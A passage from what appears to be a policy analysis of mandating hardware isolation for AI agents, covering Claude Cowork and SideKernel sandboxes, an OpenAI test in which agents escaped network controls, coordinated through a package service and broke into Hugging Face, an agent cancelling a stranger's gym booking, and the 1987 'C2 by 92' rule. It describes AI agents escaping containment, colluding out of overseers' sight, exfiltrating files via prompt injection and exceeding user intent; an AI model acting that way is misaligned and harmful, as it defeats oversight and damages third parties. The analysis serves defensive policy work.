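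The start-up failures often have ordinary causes. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork* help page explains that the product will not open on a Windows computer if the Virtual Machine Platform feature is off, and that turning it on requires a restart. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* tells Windows users how to restart the service that runs the virtual machine, and what to do if the download fails because their storage settings point to a second drive. Users also complained about memory. Neowin's *Claude on Windows is eating up massive amounts of RAM* reports that once someone had used Cowork, the application started a 1.8 GB virtual machine at every launch, even if they only wanted to chat. That is more than a fifth of the memory on an 8 GB laptop.

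Companies had a different objection, which was that their security software can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to watch running programs for signs of an attack, but the virtual machine appears to that software as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Claude's activity afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A hardware-isolation mandate could therefore conflict with a firm's own security rules if they require live monitoring.

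The software that manages a virtual machine can have security flaws too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability list, describes a flaw in the Windows service that ran Cowork's virtual machine. The service had the highest privileges on the computer, and an ordinary local user could exploit the flaw to gain more access. Anthropic has fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574*, from the US government's vulnerability database, records that the Mac application checked whether the virtual machine's disk image was present but not whether anyone had tampered with it. Both flaws come from using a virtual machine, but they aren't a reason to avoid one, because an attacker already needed access to the computer to exploit either.

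Anthropic has since moved much of this work to its own servers. Remote sessions began in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, and new tasks on its Pro and Max plans have run remotely since 6 October, according to *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Existing desktop deployments can still run locally. The move avoids the start-up problems, but Anthropic's servers now process any local files the agent opens, and a company's endpoint software can't monitor activity there either. Anthropic also warns that no sandbox applies when Claude clicks and types in the applications on a user's screen.

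### Two ways out that left the hypervisor intact

In Cowork, hidden instructions in a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The file also contained a key to that account, which Claude used for the upload. Cowork's outbound filter checked only where the data was going, so it let the documents through to Anthropic's own service. Someone outside the company reported the flaw to Anthropic.

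The engineers now advise treating each entry on their list of permitted destinations as allowing everything possible at that address, which in this case included storing files in a stranger's account. They had previously thought of the destinations as safe places. They added a second check that rejects any request to Anthropic without the session's own token. This check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from others, so an agent that took over the guest's kernel might be able to bypass it. Ghosh's system avoids this weakness by applying such rules on the host.

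From this and other incidents, Anthropic's engineers conclude that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp (Linux's filter for system calls) were dependable, and that the filter they had written themselves failed. This makes sense, since the standard components have survived years of attack. But attackers usually take the easiest way out, and while the filter was weak they had little reason to attack the hypervisor. The finding is therefore good evidence that builders should worry about their own code first, but weaker evidence that the hypervisor would withstand a determined agent.

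In July 2026, two months after the account appeared, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed a second way out. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that they used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to take full control of the virtual machine. They could then read files across the Mac, including cloud credentials, through a shared connection that exposed the host's whole file system. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 people were running Cowork this way.

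Apple's hypervisor does not seem to have failed. Cowork had connected the host's files to the virtual machine and relied on the guest's kernel to keep ordinary sessions away from them. Hardware isolation is supposed to remove the need to rely on the guest's kernel. Firecracker avoids the problem by not sharing host folders with its guests. A desktop agent that works on the user's documents can't easily avoid sharing folders, but it could share only the one the user chose. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that Anthropic partly dealt with the problem by making cloud sessions the default, which left people who still ran Cowork locally to tighten their own settings.

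A rule that merely required a virtual machine would have found nothing wrong with Cowork before either disclosure.

### MicroVMs on a programmer's own computer

Prasakis built SideKernel to find out whether programmers who use Claude Code on a Mac could have the stronger isolation of a virtual machine without the difficulties Cowork had. One command uses Apple's virtualization software to start a microVM with Claude installed and the current folder attached. A small program on the host adds the login to Claude's requests, so the login stays outside the microVM. Users can paste in screenshots, bring in other files after approving each one, and keep the software they have installed for later sessions.

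Prasakis chose these features based on his survey. Of the 33 people who used a sandbox or had stopped using one, eight complained of having to set everything up from scratch, eight of trouble with networking and seven of difficulty sharing files. He turned these complaints into 23 tests and ran them on SideKernel and four similar products. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12 each. SideKernel passed eight of the nine file-sharing tests and Docker passed six, while Docker passed all five networking tests and SideKernel passed three.

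A pass means only that the product has a documented feature for the task. The tests don't measure ease of use or security. Prasakis scored his own product, tried it on two generations of Apple processor and one version of macOS, and acknowledges that it has had no formal security review. He also excluded sandboxes based on Apple's Seatbelt, so the results can't show whether a programmer who switched from Claude Code's built-in sandbox to a microVM would be any safer. They do show that one person could, as part of a university course, build a microVM with most of the conveniences users asked for, so a large company should be able to as well.

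Some of those conveniences weaken the protection. The agent can change or delete anything in the attached folder. If it starts a server inside the microVM, SideKernel automatically exposes that server to the host, so a hostile agent could serve the user malicious content. SideKernel can also block all network access except to Anthropic's service. Files leaked from Cowork through that same service, so the protection depends on whether SideKernel blocks requests that use a stranger's key. The microVM runs Linux, so it can't be used to test native Mac applications.

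Never having considered a sandbox may be a bigger obstacle than finding one awkward to use. Of the 35 survey respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered one, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. (They could give more than one reason.) If the survey is representative, a sandbox that was on by default would reach most people who have never used one, without any law.

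Linux users can build something similar from free software, with more effort. A guide in Fedora Magazine explains how to run Claude Code in a microVM through Podman, a tool for running containers. The default memory is so small that the system may kill the agent's programs partway through a task, so the guide raises it to 4 GB. The microVM always starts as the administrator, whatever the container's settings, so a script has to switch to an ordinary user. To share the project folder, the user must match file ownership between the host and the microVM and relabel the files for Fedora's security software. Otherwise the agent can't open them, or the files it creates belong to the wrong account. With one older version of the software, the Enter key did not work in the agent.

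The guide includes a script that automates the set-up, but this set-up protects only the host. It keeps Claude's login inside the microVM and doesn't limit outbound connections, yet it would satisfy a rule that required only a hypervisor. The guide warns that a microVM is not a bulletproof boundary, and recommends a full virtual machine or a cloud one for software that might be dangerous.

### One rule for all three products

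Anthropic chose a different level of isolation for each product, based on where the agent ran and how well its users could supervise it. A law could instead have required every agent to run its commands in a virtual machine from the start.

Hardware-enforced isolation would probably have made Claude.ai slightly safer. Anthropic would have had to replace gVisor with something like Firecracker, or put a virtual machine around it. AWS's experience suggests that this adds little overhead on a provider's own servers, and users would not have had to change any settings. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone ever escaped gVisor, so the change would only have guarded against a possible future escape. That still seems worthwhile, because many customers depend on the same infrastructure.

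The rule would have had mixed effects on Claude Code. It would have protected people who switch off every check, provided they obeyed it, but obstructed people who write Mac applications and people whose computers can't run virtual machines. Others would have been tempted to attach their whole home folder to the virtual machine for convenience, which would have put their credentials back within the agent's reach. Claude Code would have been better off with a looser rule that required some enforced boundary around the whole program, with credentials out of reach and the network closed by default. That rule would have stopped the theft in the February exercise, and a company could have met it with an operating-system sandbox or a virtual machine.

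Cowork already had a virtual machine, so the rule would have changed nothing at first and would have prevented neither of the two ways out. Its later effect would have depended on the wording. A rule requiring the whole agent to stay inside the virtual machine would have stopped Anthropic from moving the loop out, and Cowork would have kept failing whenever the virtual machine did. A rule covering only the commands would have allowed the move but left Claude's file tools on the host with no hardware boundary.

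The version of Claude that Anthropic offers to governments takes the narrower approach of isolating only part of the agent in a local virtual machine. Anthropic's documentation says that shell commands and code written by the model always run inside the virtual machine, while the agent loop, file tools and web requests run outside it under separate controls. A government that required hardware isolation in the products it buys would have to decide whether this arrangement qualifies.

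## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents got around the test's network restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attacks on Anthropic's products came from people who hid an instruction in a file or wrote a deceptive prompt, whereas OpenAI's agents themselves spent days looking for a way out. They faced several kinds of control, including a virtual machine, so the incident is a good case for asking what a hypervisor requirement would have prevented.

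Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August and engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside reviewers also worked at OpenAI over six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, so the account of which barriers held depends mainly on OpenAI's own reporting.

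### A container with one permitted way out

OpenAI's technical report describes a research system that gave each test or training run its own container, with a command line, a browser and the ability to install software. The design was meant to give an agent a usable computer while controlling its network connections separately. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls these sandboxes "isolated virtual computers in the cloud".

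Agents often need to install software packages, which normally come from public websites. OpenAI did not want its containers to contact those sites, so it ran a copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Agents requested packages from Artifactory, which could fetch them from the internet. The agents therefore had no direct internet access, but they could still reach a program that did.

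The incident centred on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure the most they could do. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, which suggests that the trouble came mostly from agents that were stuck.

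### Warnings in May and June

The problems with Artifactory, the package service, began two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files it could not download, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later another agent left a note there asking any other agent to upload a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They could do this without breaking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

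By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around then, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July. On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

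The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared login from new research, blocked the flaw it had found and rebuilt the service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI therefore had 46 days between the first successful use of Artifactory to reach the internet and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may also have had earlier warnings. The technology news site The Stack relays a *Financial Times* report that people had told the company its way of training models could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

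### The intrusion and its discovery

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used it between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They were looking for answers to the test, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins left in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

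Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed logins with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers. They gained full control of at least one of the machines those workers ran on and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI.

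OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion through a different attack. On 19 July its monitoring flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials, because agents in a later test were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. About four hours later, before responders began stopping the tests, agents broke out of an Artifactory container and took over the server running it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

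### Did anything cross the hypervisor?

The containers failed to confine the agents. On 9 July two agents, working independently, each gained root access (full administrative control) on the virtual machine that held the test sandbox. On 19 July agents broke out of Artifactory's container through a flaw in the Linux kernel, which the container shared with its server.

An agent with root access in a virtual machine is still confined by the hypervisor, and OpenAI does not report that any agent got past it. OpenAI's timeline says the agents exploited the "host kernel" on 19 July, referring to the kernel of the server that ran Artifactory's container. That server was part of a cloud provider's managed cluster and may well have been a virtual machine.

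No agent is publicly known to have broken through a hypervisor. This is weak evidence that the hypervisor would have withstood a serious attempt, because the agents had an easier way out. They may also have been close to controlling the virtual machines without breaking the hypervisor. According to OpenAI's summary, by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machine environments, and anyone who administers virtual machines can usually start, stop and alter them from outside.

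### The network, the credentials and the alarms

The outbound network control worked as OpenAI intended when it blocked the second of the two agents with root access from connecting directly to the internet. The agent then went through Artifactory, which the control allowed it to contact. Cowork's filter could also be bypassed through a destination it allowed.

Agents did not need to take over the virtual machine to reach the internet. Some had reached it through Artifactory the day before the first agent gained root access, and others had done the same in May. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist and published by iximiuz Labs, concludes more generally that limited network access soon becomes full access.

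The package service failed in more ways than any other layer. It gave agents a route to the internet. It also let about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchange tools and passwords, because all of them could write to it. A hypervisor does not stop virtual machines from passing messages through a service they are all allowed to use.

Credentials were a weak point at both companies. OpenAI had issued one Artifactory login to many workloads. The Hugging Face logins were harder for OpenAI to control because they belonged to strangers and were already public. Restricting the agents' own credentials would not have removed those logins from the internet. Inside Hugging Face, the agents kept finding more credentials that gave them deeper access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists replacing its credentials among the remedies, along with stricter controls on what may run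 in its clusters and faster alerts.

Monitoring worked only partly, and too late. OpenAI had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version, which it improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the responders looked at one and let the test continue.

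### What a hypervisor rule would have changed

The ExploitGym sandbox would probably have complied with a rule that agents must run inside a virtual machine, because it was already inside one. Even a stricter rule requiring a separate microVM for each agent would very likely not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. The two agents of 9 July would have had root access inside a microVM, with the same outbound control and the same package service, and the other agents didn't need root access.

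The container escape of 19 July is better evidence for hardware isolation. If Artifactory's container had run in its own microVM, the kernel flaw would have given the agents control of only that microVM's kernel, and they would have needed a second flaw to take over the server. But a rule requiring agents to run behind hardware isolation might not have applied to Artifactory, which was ordinary supporting software that the agents had taken over. The escape also came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, so it played no part in the intrusion.

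Hugging Face's workers opened datasets uploaded by strangers, the kind of job that cloud providers run in virtual machines. Running each worker in a microVM might have slowed the agents in reaching the host machine, but it would not have protected any credentials the worker could read. A rule for operators of agents would not have covered these workers, because Hugging Face was not running an agent on them.

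Isolation held at Modal, a cloud company, but the agents still used its service to stage their attack on Hugging Face. One of Modal's customers had put up a page that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said in a statement to Reuters, reproduced by Willison, that neither the platform nor its isolation was compromised. The agents did not need to escape from Modal's sandbox because they could attack Hugging Face from inside it.

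Cutting the network completely would have done more. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew, in *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, that tests of this kind belong in an environment with no internet connection. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents did not need a caching proxy. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages into the sandbox before each test. Removing network access suits a hacking test much better than a deployed agent, which usually needs a connection to do its work.

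### OpenAI's changes to isolation

On 20 July OpenAI made hardware isolation compulsory in its research container system by requiring every workload to use a microVM sandbox. At first it also blocked all outbound network access for those workloads. It cut them off from Artifactory too, and later removed Artifactory from the system.

The technical report describes the longer-term plan under the heading "Confined execution and defense in depth". High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Separate network controls apply to that code at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, so an agent that defeats the first set still faces the second. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that such code can reach, so that none offers an easier way around the sandbox.

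Supporters of a mandate can fairly point out that the company with the most direct experience of a mass breakout decided containers were no longer enough for risky work, and made the stronger isolation mandatory for its researchers. But OpenAI changed the network and the package service at the same time, so its experience cannot show how much the microVMs contributed. Its requirement is also narrower than a general mandate, because the plan covers high-risk and untrusted code in OpenAI's own research systems, not the agents its customers run.

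The changes also did not close every gap in the network. The DNS case that Ghosh describes happened in an OpenAI training sandbox in September, two months after the microVM order. If that sandbox complied with the order, an agent communicated with the outside despite OpenAI's own hypervisor mandate.

OpenAI reports that its response required substantial engineering work and brought significant cost and delay to its research, including a pause in some training. It gives no separate figure for isolation, but the experience of cloud providers suggests that the microVMs were a small part of the total cost.

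### False assurance, or a better rule?

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) found that the best models escaped from containers in about half of their attempts, and that a newer model escaped at least once in every scenario. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that a model specialised for hacking escaped from an ordinary virtual machine in a test.

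The researchers planted a weakness in every container scenario, so the result shows that capable models will find and use a known fault, but it doesn't measure how often real containers have one. Like the events of 19 July, it still supports moving risky agents out of plain containers. The virtual machine result is a bigger problem for a mandate because it concerns the boundary that the mandate would require. However, it comes from one engineer's trial on his own computer, so it can't be used to estimate how often other virtual machines would fail.

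Some people conclude that a mandate would give false assurance, because a company would install a virtual machine, record that it had met the rule and pay less attention to everything else. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) introduces the Trail of Bits finding with the words "It won't work", but adds no evidence to it. OpenAI's case gives some support to the concern about false assurance. The company had validated its sandbox before the incident, and people who have done that have a reason to dismiss a strange alert. A certificate of compliance could have given them another.

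Trail of Bits itself argues that operators need better virtual machines and quicker updates. The same model did not escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the host machine through flaws that already had fixes, and it might have got further with more time. On this reading, a mandate should require a hypervisor that exposes little code to the guest, and should set a deadline for installing security updates. The engineer also recommends tight permissions, active monitoring, a limit on how long an agent may run and a fresh environment for each use.

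A rule requiring small hypervisors would be harder to write than a deadline for installing updates. A regulator would have to decide how small a hypervisor must be, and developers would soon find ways to get around a limit on lines of code by changing how they count them. An updating deadline is easier to check, but it helps only against flaws that somebody has already fixed. It might have prevented the container escape of 19 July, which relied on a recent public flaw. The flaws in Artifactory that let the agents out in July were unknown to its maker, so no deadline would have helped.

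Some invented figures can help compare the two views. Suppose a determined agent has a 20% chance of breaking out of its container and, independently, a 50% chance of getting out through a package service. Its total chance of escape is 60%. Replacing the container with a microVM that the agent has only a 2% chance of breaking out of lowers the total to 51%. Keeping the container but securing the package service, so that the agent has only a 5% chance of getting out through it, lowers the total to 24%. Doing both lowers it to about 7%.

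In this example, the microVM lowers the chance of an escape by nine percentage points if the package service is weak and by 17 if it is secure. The case for requiring hardware isolation therefore gets stronger as an operator fixes its other weaknesses. False assurance could cancel the benefit. An operator that adds the microVM, leaves the package service weak and then feels safe enough to run 18% more of these tests will have about as many escapes as before.

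The false-assurance objection seems right about a rule that requires only a virtual machine. It is a poor argument against a rule that also requires controls on the network and shared services, which is close to what OpenAI now requires of itself. OpenAI warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and its own history that summer supports that warning.

### A test with the safeguards off

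All of this happened in an evaluation, and a deployed agent would behave differently. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, given them some tasks that may have been impossible, and let them work on these for far longer than its products allow. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but without its usual safeguards.

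Those safeguards seem to matter a great deal. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. These results are partly preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. Even so, the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent will try to break out.

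The incident is better evidence of what an agent can do once it tries. An attacker may want an agent to behave this way and can choose a model without safeguards. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon be about as capable. The incident is therefore more relevant to a rule-maker concerned mainly with deliberate attackers than to one concerned with office assistants.

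### The gym booking

A month later an ordinary user's agent did harm without escaping from anything. An Australian named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, had been experimenting with OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for its user. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, which follows a report by ABC News in Australia, he asked it to book gym classes. The agent found it could book much further ahead than the gym's rules allowed.

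Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked if he could move up. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places in the booking system, tried this on the person at the top of the list, and told Andrew that he was now third. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not. He then had it write to the software's supplier to explain the flaw.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discusses the gym case alongside the laboratories' far more serious incidents. In both, an agent went beyond what its user wanted in order to finish a task. But the gym agent used the connection to the booking service that it needed for Andrew's task. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the fault lay in the booking software, which did not check whether the person cancelling a place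 held it. The agent could therefore cancel a stranger's place, though it had no right to.

A virtual machine around OpenClaw would have made no difference, because its list of permitted destinations would have had to include the gym, and the damage happened on the gym's side. A check in the booking software would have prevented it. A rule that the agent must ask before doing anything that affects another person probably would have too, because Andrew tried to reverse the cancellation as soon as he understood it. Anthropic found that people approve routine prompts without much thought, but a question about removing a stranger from a waiting list would have been unusual enough to notice.

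The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice with much the same advice the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and have a person approve their actions, particularly where other people may be affected. It also asks companies that build online services to check who is using them. The notice does not mention virtual machines. The person who lost a place on the list had never agreed to deal with an agent, which is a reason to regulate agents even when their owners accept the risk. In this case, though, the useful rule would have covered the agent's actions rather than the machine it ran on.

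## The US government's rule that its computers meet a security class by 1992

OpenAI could require microVMs for its research because it ran the systems itself. A government that requires a security measure has to define it for products that other companies build, and then somebody has to check those products. The United States tried this in 1987, when it gave federal agencies five years to bring their shared computers up to a security level called C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

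The level came from the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. According to the National Computer Security Center, the part of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for the criteria, they first appeared in August 1983, and the Department of Defense adopted them with a few changes in December 1985. They rank systems in seven classes, which from lowest to highest are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1.

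### What C2 required

*National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by NTISSC, a federal committee on computer security, lists four main features of a C2 system. Each user logs in individually. The system records security-relevant events, limits each user to the information they are allowed to see, and prevents users from obtaining data that others have left behind, for example in reused memory.

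The policy bound executive-branch agencies and their contractors, but only for computers shared by people with different rights to the classified or sensitive information on them. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988) repeated the 1992 deadline for the armed forces and exempted personal computers too simple to support such controls.

C2 keeps users apart but does not confine programs, so it would not limit a coding agent running in a developer's account. Class B1 is more relevant to agents because a B1 system labels information by sensitivity and must stop an untrusted program from copying secret data to where people with lower clearance can read it.

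The Orange Book's creators wanted much more security than C2 required. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that they called B1 "training wheels" and expected companies to move on quickly to the higher classes. Few customers wanted products in those classes. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, spent years on a highly secure hypervisor and cancelled its evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. By then only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Lipner suggests that this scarcity may be why the government turned to C2, which ordinary commercial systems could reach.

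The 1987 policy required C2-level protection but did not mention evaluated products. An agency could therefore formally comply by using any system that had the required features, and the Department of the Navy's *Controlled Access Protection* interprets the requirement this way. But an agency that wanted independent assurance that a product had those features needed an evaluation.

### A year in evaluation

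The NSA evaluated products for free. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, a guide from the mid-1990s, describes the stages. A company first had to show that its product had a market in defence or intelligence and could plausibly meet the criteria. Evaluators then checked whether the design and documentation were complete. About five of them spent 7 to 10 days on a preliminary review, usually at the company's offices. If the product passed, a team began the full evaluation. It studied the design, ran the company's tests and added its own. Products that passed the full evaluation went on the Evaluated Products List.

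For a C2 or B1 product, the full evaluation took about a year after the preliminary review. The programme advised companies to schedule that review eight months before release. A company that followed this advice and had no problems would therefore still sell its product for about four months before receiving a rating. Earlier evaluations had taken longer because companies were still fixing their documents and tests during the evaluation.

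The law also narrowed the programme's reach. Congress had made the NSA responsible for securing classified information and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for sensitive unclassified information. The NSA's evaluators could accept only products meant to protect classified information, although the 1987 policy covered both kinds.

Companies also found that evaluators decided what the criteria meant. An early draft of the criteria listed IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. People at the time blamed the lower rating on RACF's failure to clear storage before reuse. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system too much. A rival product that cleared it received C2. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding design documents for C2 systems that went well beyond what the companies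 thought the Orange Book required. The companies hired people to write these documents, mainly to satisfy the evaluators. A former employee of one company told Lipner that evaluators wanted protection against hostile programs on a computer that could run only administrative software.

A rule requiring virtual machines would cause the same disputes, for example over products such as Claude Cowork that run only part of the agent inside one.

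### How many products qualified

Lipner counts 12 completed C2 evaluations by 1990, some of them repeat evaluations of the same product. Across all classes, he counts 30 evaluations from 1984 through 1992 and another 46 from 1993 through 1998, including 17 in 1994. About three in five therefore came after the deadline year. The rule may have worked, but slowly, since a company that responded to it in 1990 or 1991 might not have had a rating until 1993 or 1994.

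The 1987 policy allowed agencies exceptions to the deadline where stronger security would cost too much, be technically unsound or interfere with operations. An official had to put the reasons in writing and name alternative measures, and the head of the agency had to keep working to remove the need for the exception. In the armed forces, an approving official could also accept other safeguards, such as physical controls, if they gave the same level of protection. These terms were sensible, but each agency granted its own exceptions and the policy did not require it to report them to anyone outside. There seems to be no public count of the exceptions, so nobody can tell how many computers the deadline changed.

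Some evidence suggests that the rule did not constrain buyers much. Lent (1995), in *C2 Certification*, cites a survey that found Microsoft's Windows NT in 23% of federal sites, and reports that its use there was growing before it had a C2 rating. But Lipner writes that agencies found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Both may be right about different years, because most large vendors eventually had their standard systems evaluated.

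### Windows NT 3.5

Microsoft designed Windows NT with C2 in mind and agreed with the government in 1992 to have it evaluated. The evaluators' final report on version 3.5 is dated 23 June 1995, almost three years after the deadline, when version 3.51 was already on sale. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* says the product joined the evaluated list that June, while a Microsoft support article dates the rating to August.

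The rating covered Windows NT only as a standalone system. Microsoft sold the server edition as a "network operating system", but evaluators were still reviewing its networking. The rating would have suited any offices that kept secret work on unconnected machines, but most buyers connected their servers to a network, a use the evaluators had not yet approved.

Microsoft also left out other components to save time and reduce the NSA's workload, not because they would have failed. The support article adds that no operating system is "C2 certified". The evaluators rated a product, but each site had to obtain its own certification for its particular hardware, software and surroundings.

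The evaluators knew about this danger, and in their guide they told companies to submit a configuration that customers were likely to use. But Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, points out that the classes were written for standalone computers, so the NSA had to issue a separate interpretation for networks. Evaluating Windows NT in stages was also a reasonable answer to the delay, because buyers would have had no rating in 1995 if the evaluators had waited to cover everything.

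Agencies that waited for an evaluated product would probably have waited a long time. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* reports that Windows NT 4.0 received a C2 rating covering networked use on 2 December 1999, more than seven years after the work began and about three years after that version went on sale. Windows 2000 replaced it a few weeks later. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*, the rating applied only to Service Pack 6a with one additional security patch, on four models of Compaq server. Strictly speaking, an agency that bought a Dell or installed the next security patch was not running the evaluated product.

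Novell, Microsoft's main rival in networking, chose to have its network evaluated from the start. According to Microsoft, Novell's NetWare 4.1 could meet C2 only if every workstation had an extra circuit card, ran MS-DOS and was configured identically. Microsoft was trying to win Novell's customers, so it had reason to make this sound bad. If the description is fair, though, Novell was also seeking a rating for a setup that few offices would have wanted.

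### The Common Criteria

The American scheme was open only to US companies, so other countries set up their own. A company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations. Governments agreed on a common scheme, the Common Criteria, which first appeared in 1996 and replaced the Orange Book in 1999. It replaced fixed classes with profiles, which are sets of requirements that a government or an industry can write for one type of product. C2 survived as one of these profiles. The National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) notes that its first version was also known as the C2 Protection Profile.

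The 1987 policy had required only security features, but NSTISSP No. 11, a US national policy issued in January 2000, made evaluation compulsory. From July 2002, agencies could buy commercial products with security functions for national security systems only if the products had been evaluated.

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding and demonstrating flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others. According to Lipner, some of the participating governments were questioning the evaluation process by 2005. They eventually concluded that examining products and their design documents in detail brought no benefit, and they moved to short lists of security features with tests for each. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's whole purpose, was not worth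 its cost.

A purchasing rule that depends on a certificate is only as good as the examination used to grant the certificate. NSTISSP No. 11 could ensure that agencies bought examined products, but not that the examination had made those products safer.

### Failure, or a slow success?

The main argument that the rule failed is that evaluation was too slow. Evaluators took a year or more to rate products that companies replaced every year or two, so agencies had to choose between an old system with a rating and a new one without. Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later worked at Microsoft, thinks the scheme did more harm than good. He adds that it diverted researchers and companies into formal models and paperwork of little use to customers, and that the government was too small a market to change how companies built software.

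The case for the rule is that the four features it required are now ordinary. Practically every business operating system comes with individual logins, access control and audit records, and most major vendors did seek C2 ratings. The National Academies report *Computers at Risk* (1991) credits the Orange Book with prompting much of the effort to make Unix more secure. However, the government directly funded some of that effort, and the report praised the criteria, not the deadline set in 1987. Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added the features anyway. Many probably would have, though perhaps later and less uniformly, because businesses with many employees on one system also needed logins and access control.

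The two assessments are compatible. The rule seems to have succeeded, to the extent that it did, where it required something companies could nearly do already and other customers also wanted. The higher classes had neither advantage and mostly disappeared. Hardware isolation for agents on a large cloud is more like C2 in this respect, since several providers already sell it to private customers. A requirement would meet more resistance on laptops, where the isolation can use too much memory or fail to start.

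### Certifying an agent's virtual machine

A hardware-isolation rule could easily repeat the Windows NT mistake. A regulator might certify a microVM with no network connection, shared folders or credentials inside it, because that version is the easiest to examine. An operator would then buy the certified product and add all three so the agent could work. Both known ways out of Claude Cowork used additions like these, which an examination of the bare virtual machine would not have covered.

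Delay would be a worse problem for agents than it was for operating systems. If a sandbox maker released a new version every month and an evaluation took a year, the certified version would be 12 releases old when its certificate arrived. It might contain flaws that already had fixes, like those the Trail of Bits agent exploited. An operator who stayed on the old version to keep the certificate would then be less safe than one who ignored the certificate and updated.

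The NSA called its partial remedy rating maintenance. The company's analyst examined each change to a rated product and presented the results to a government board, which could extend the rating without a full evaluation. This was much quicker, but it relied on the company to judge its own changes.

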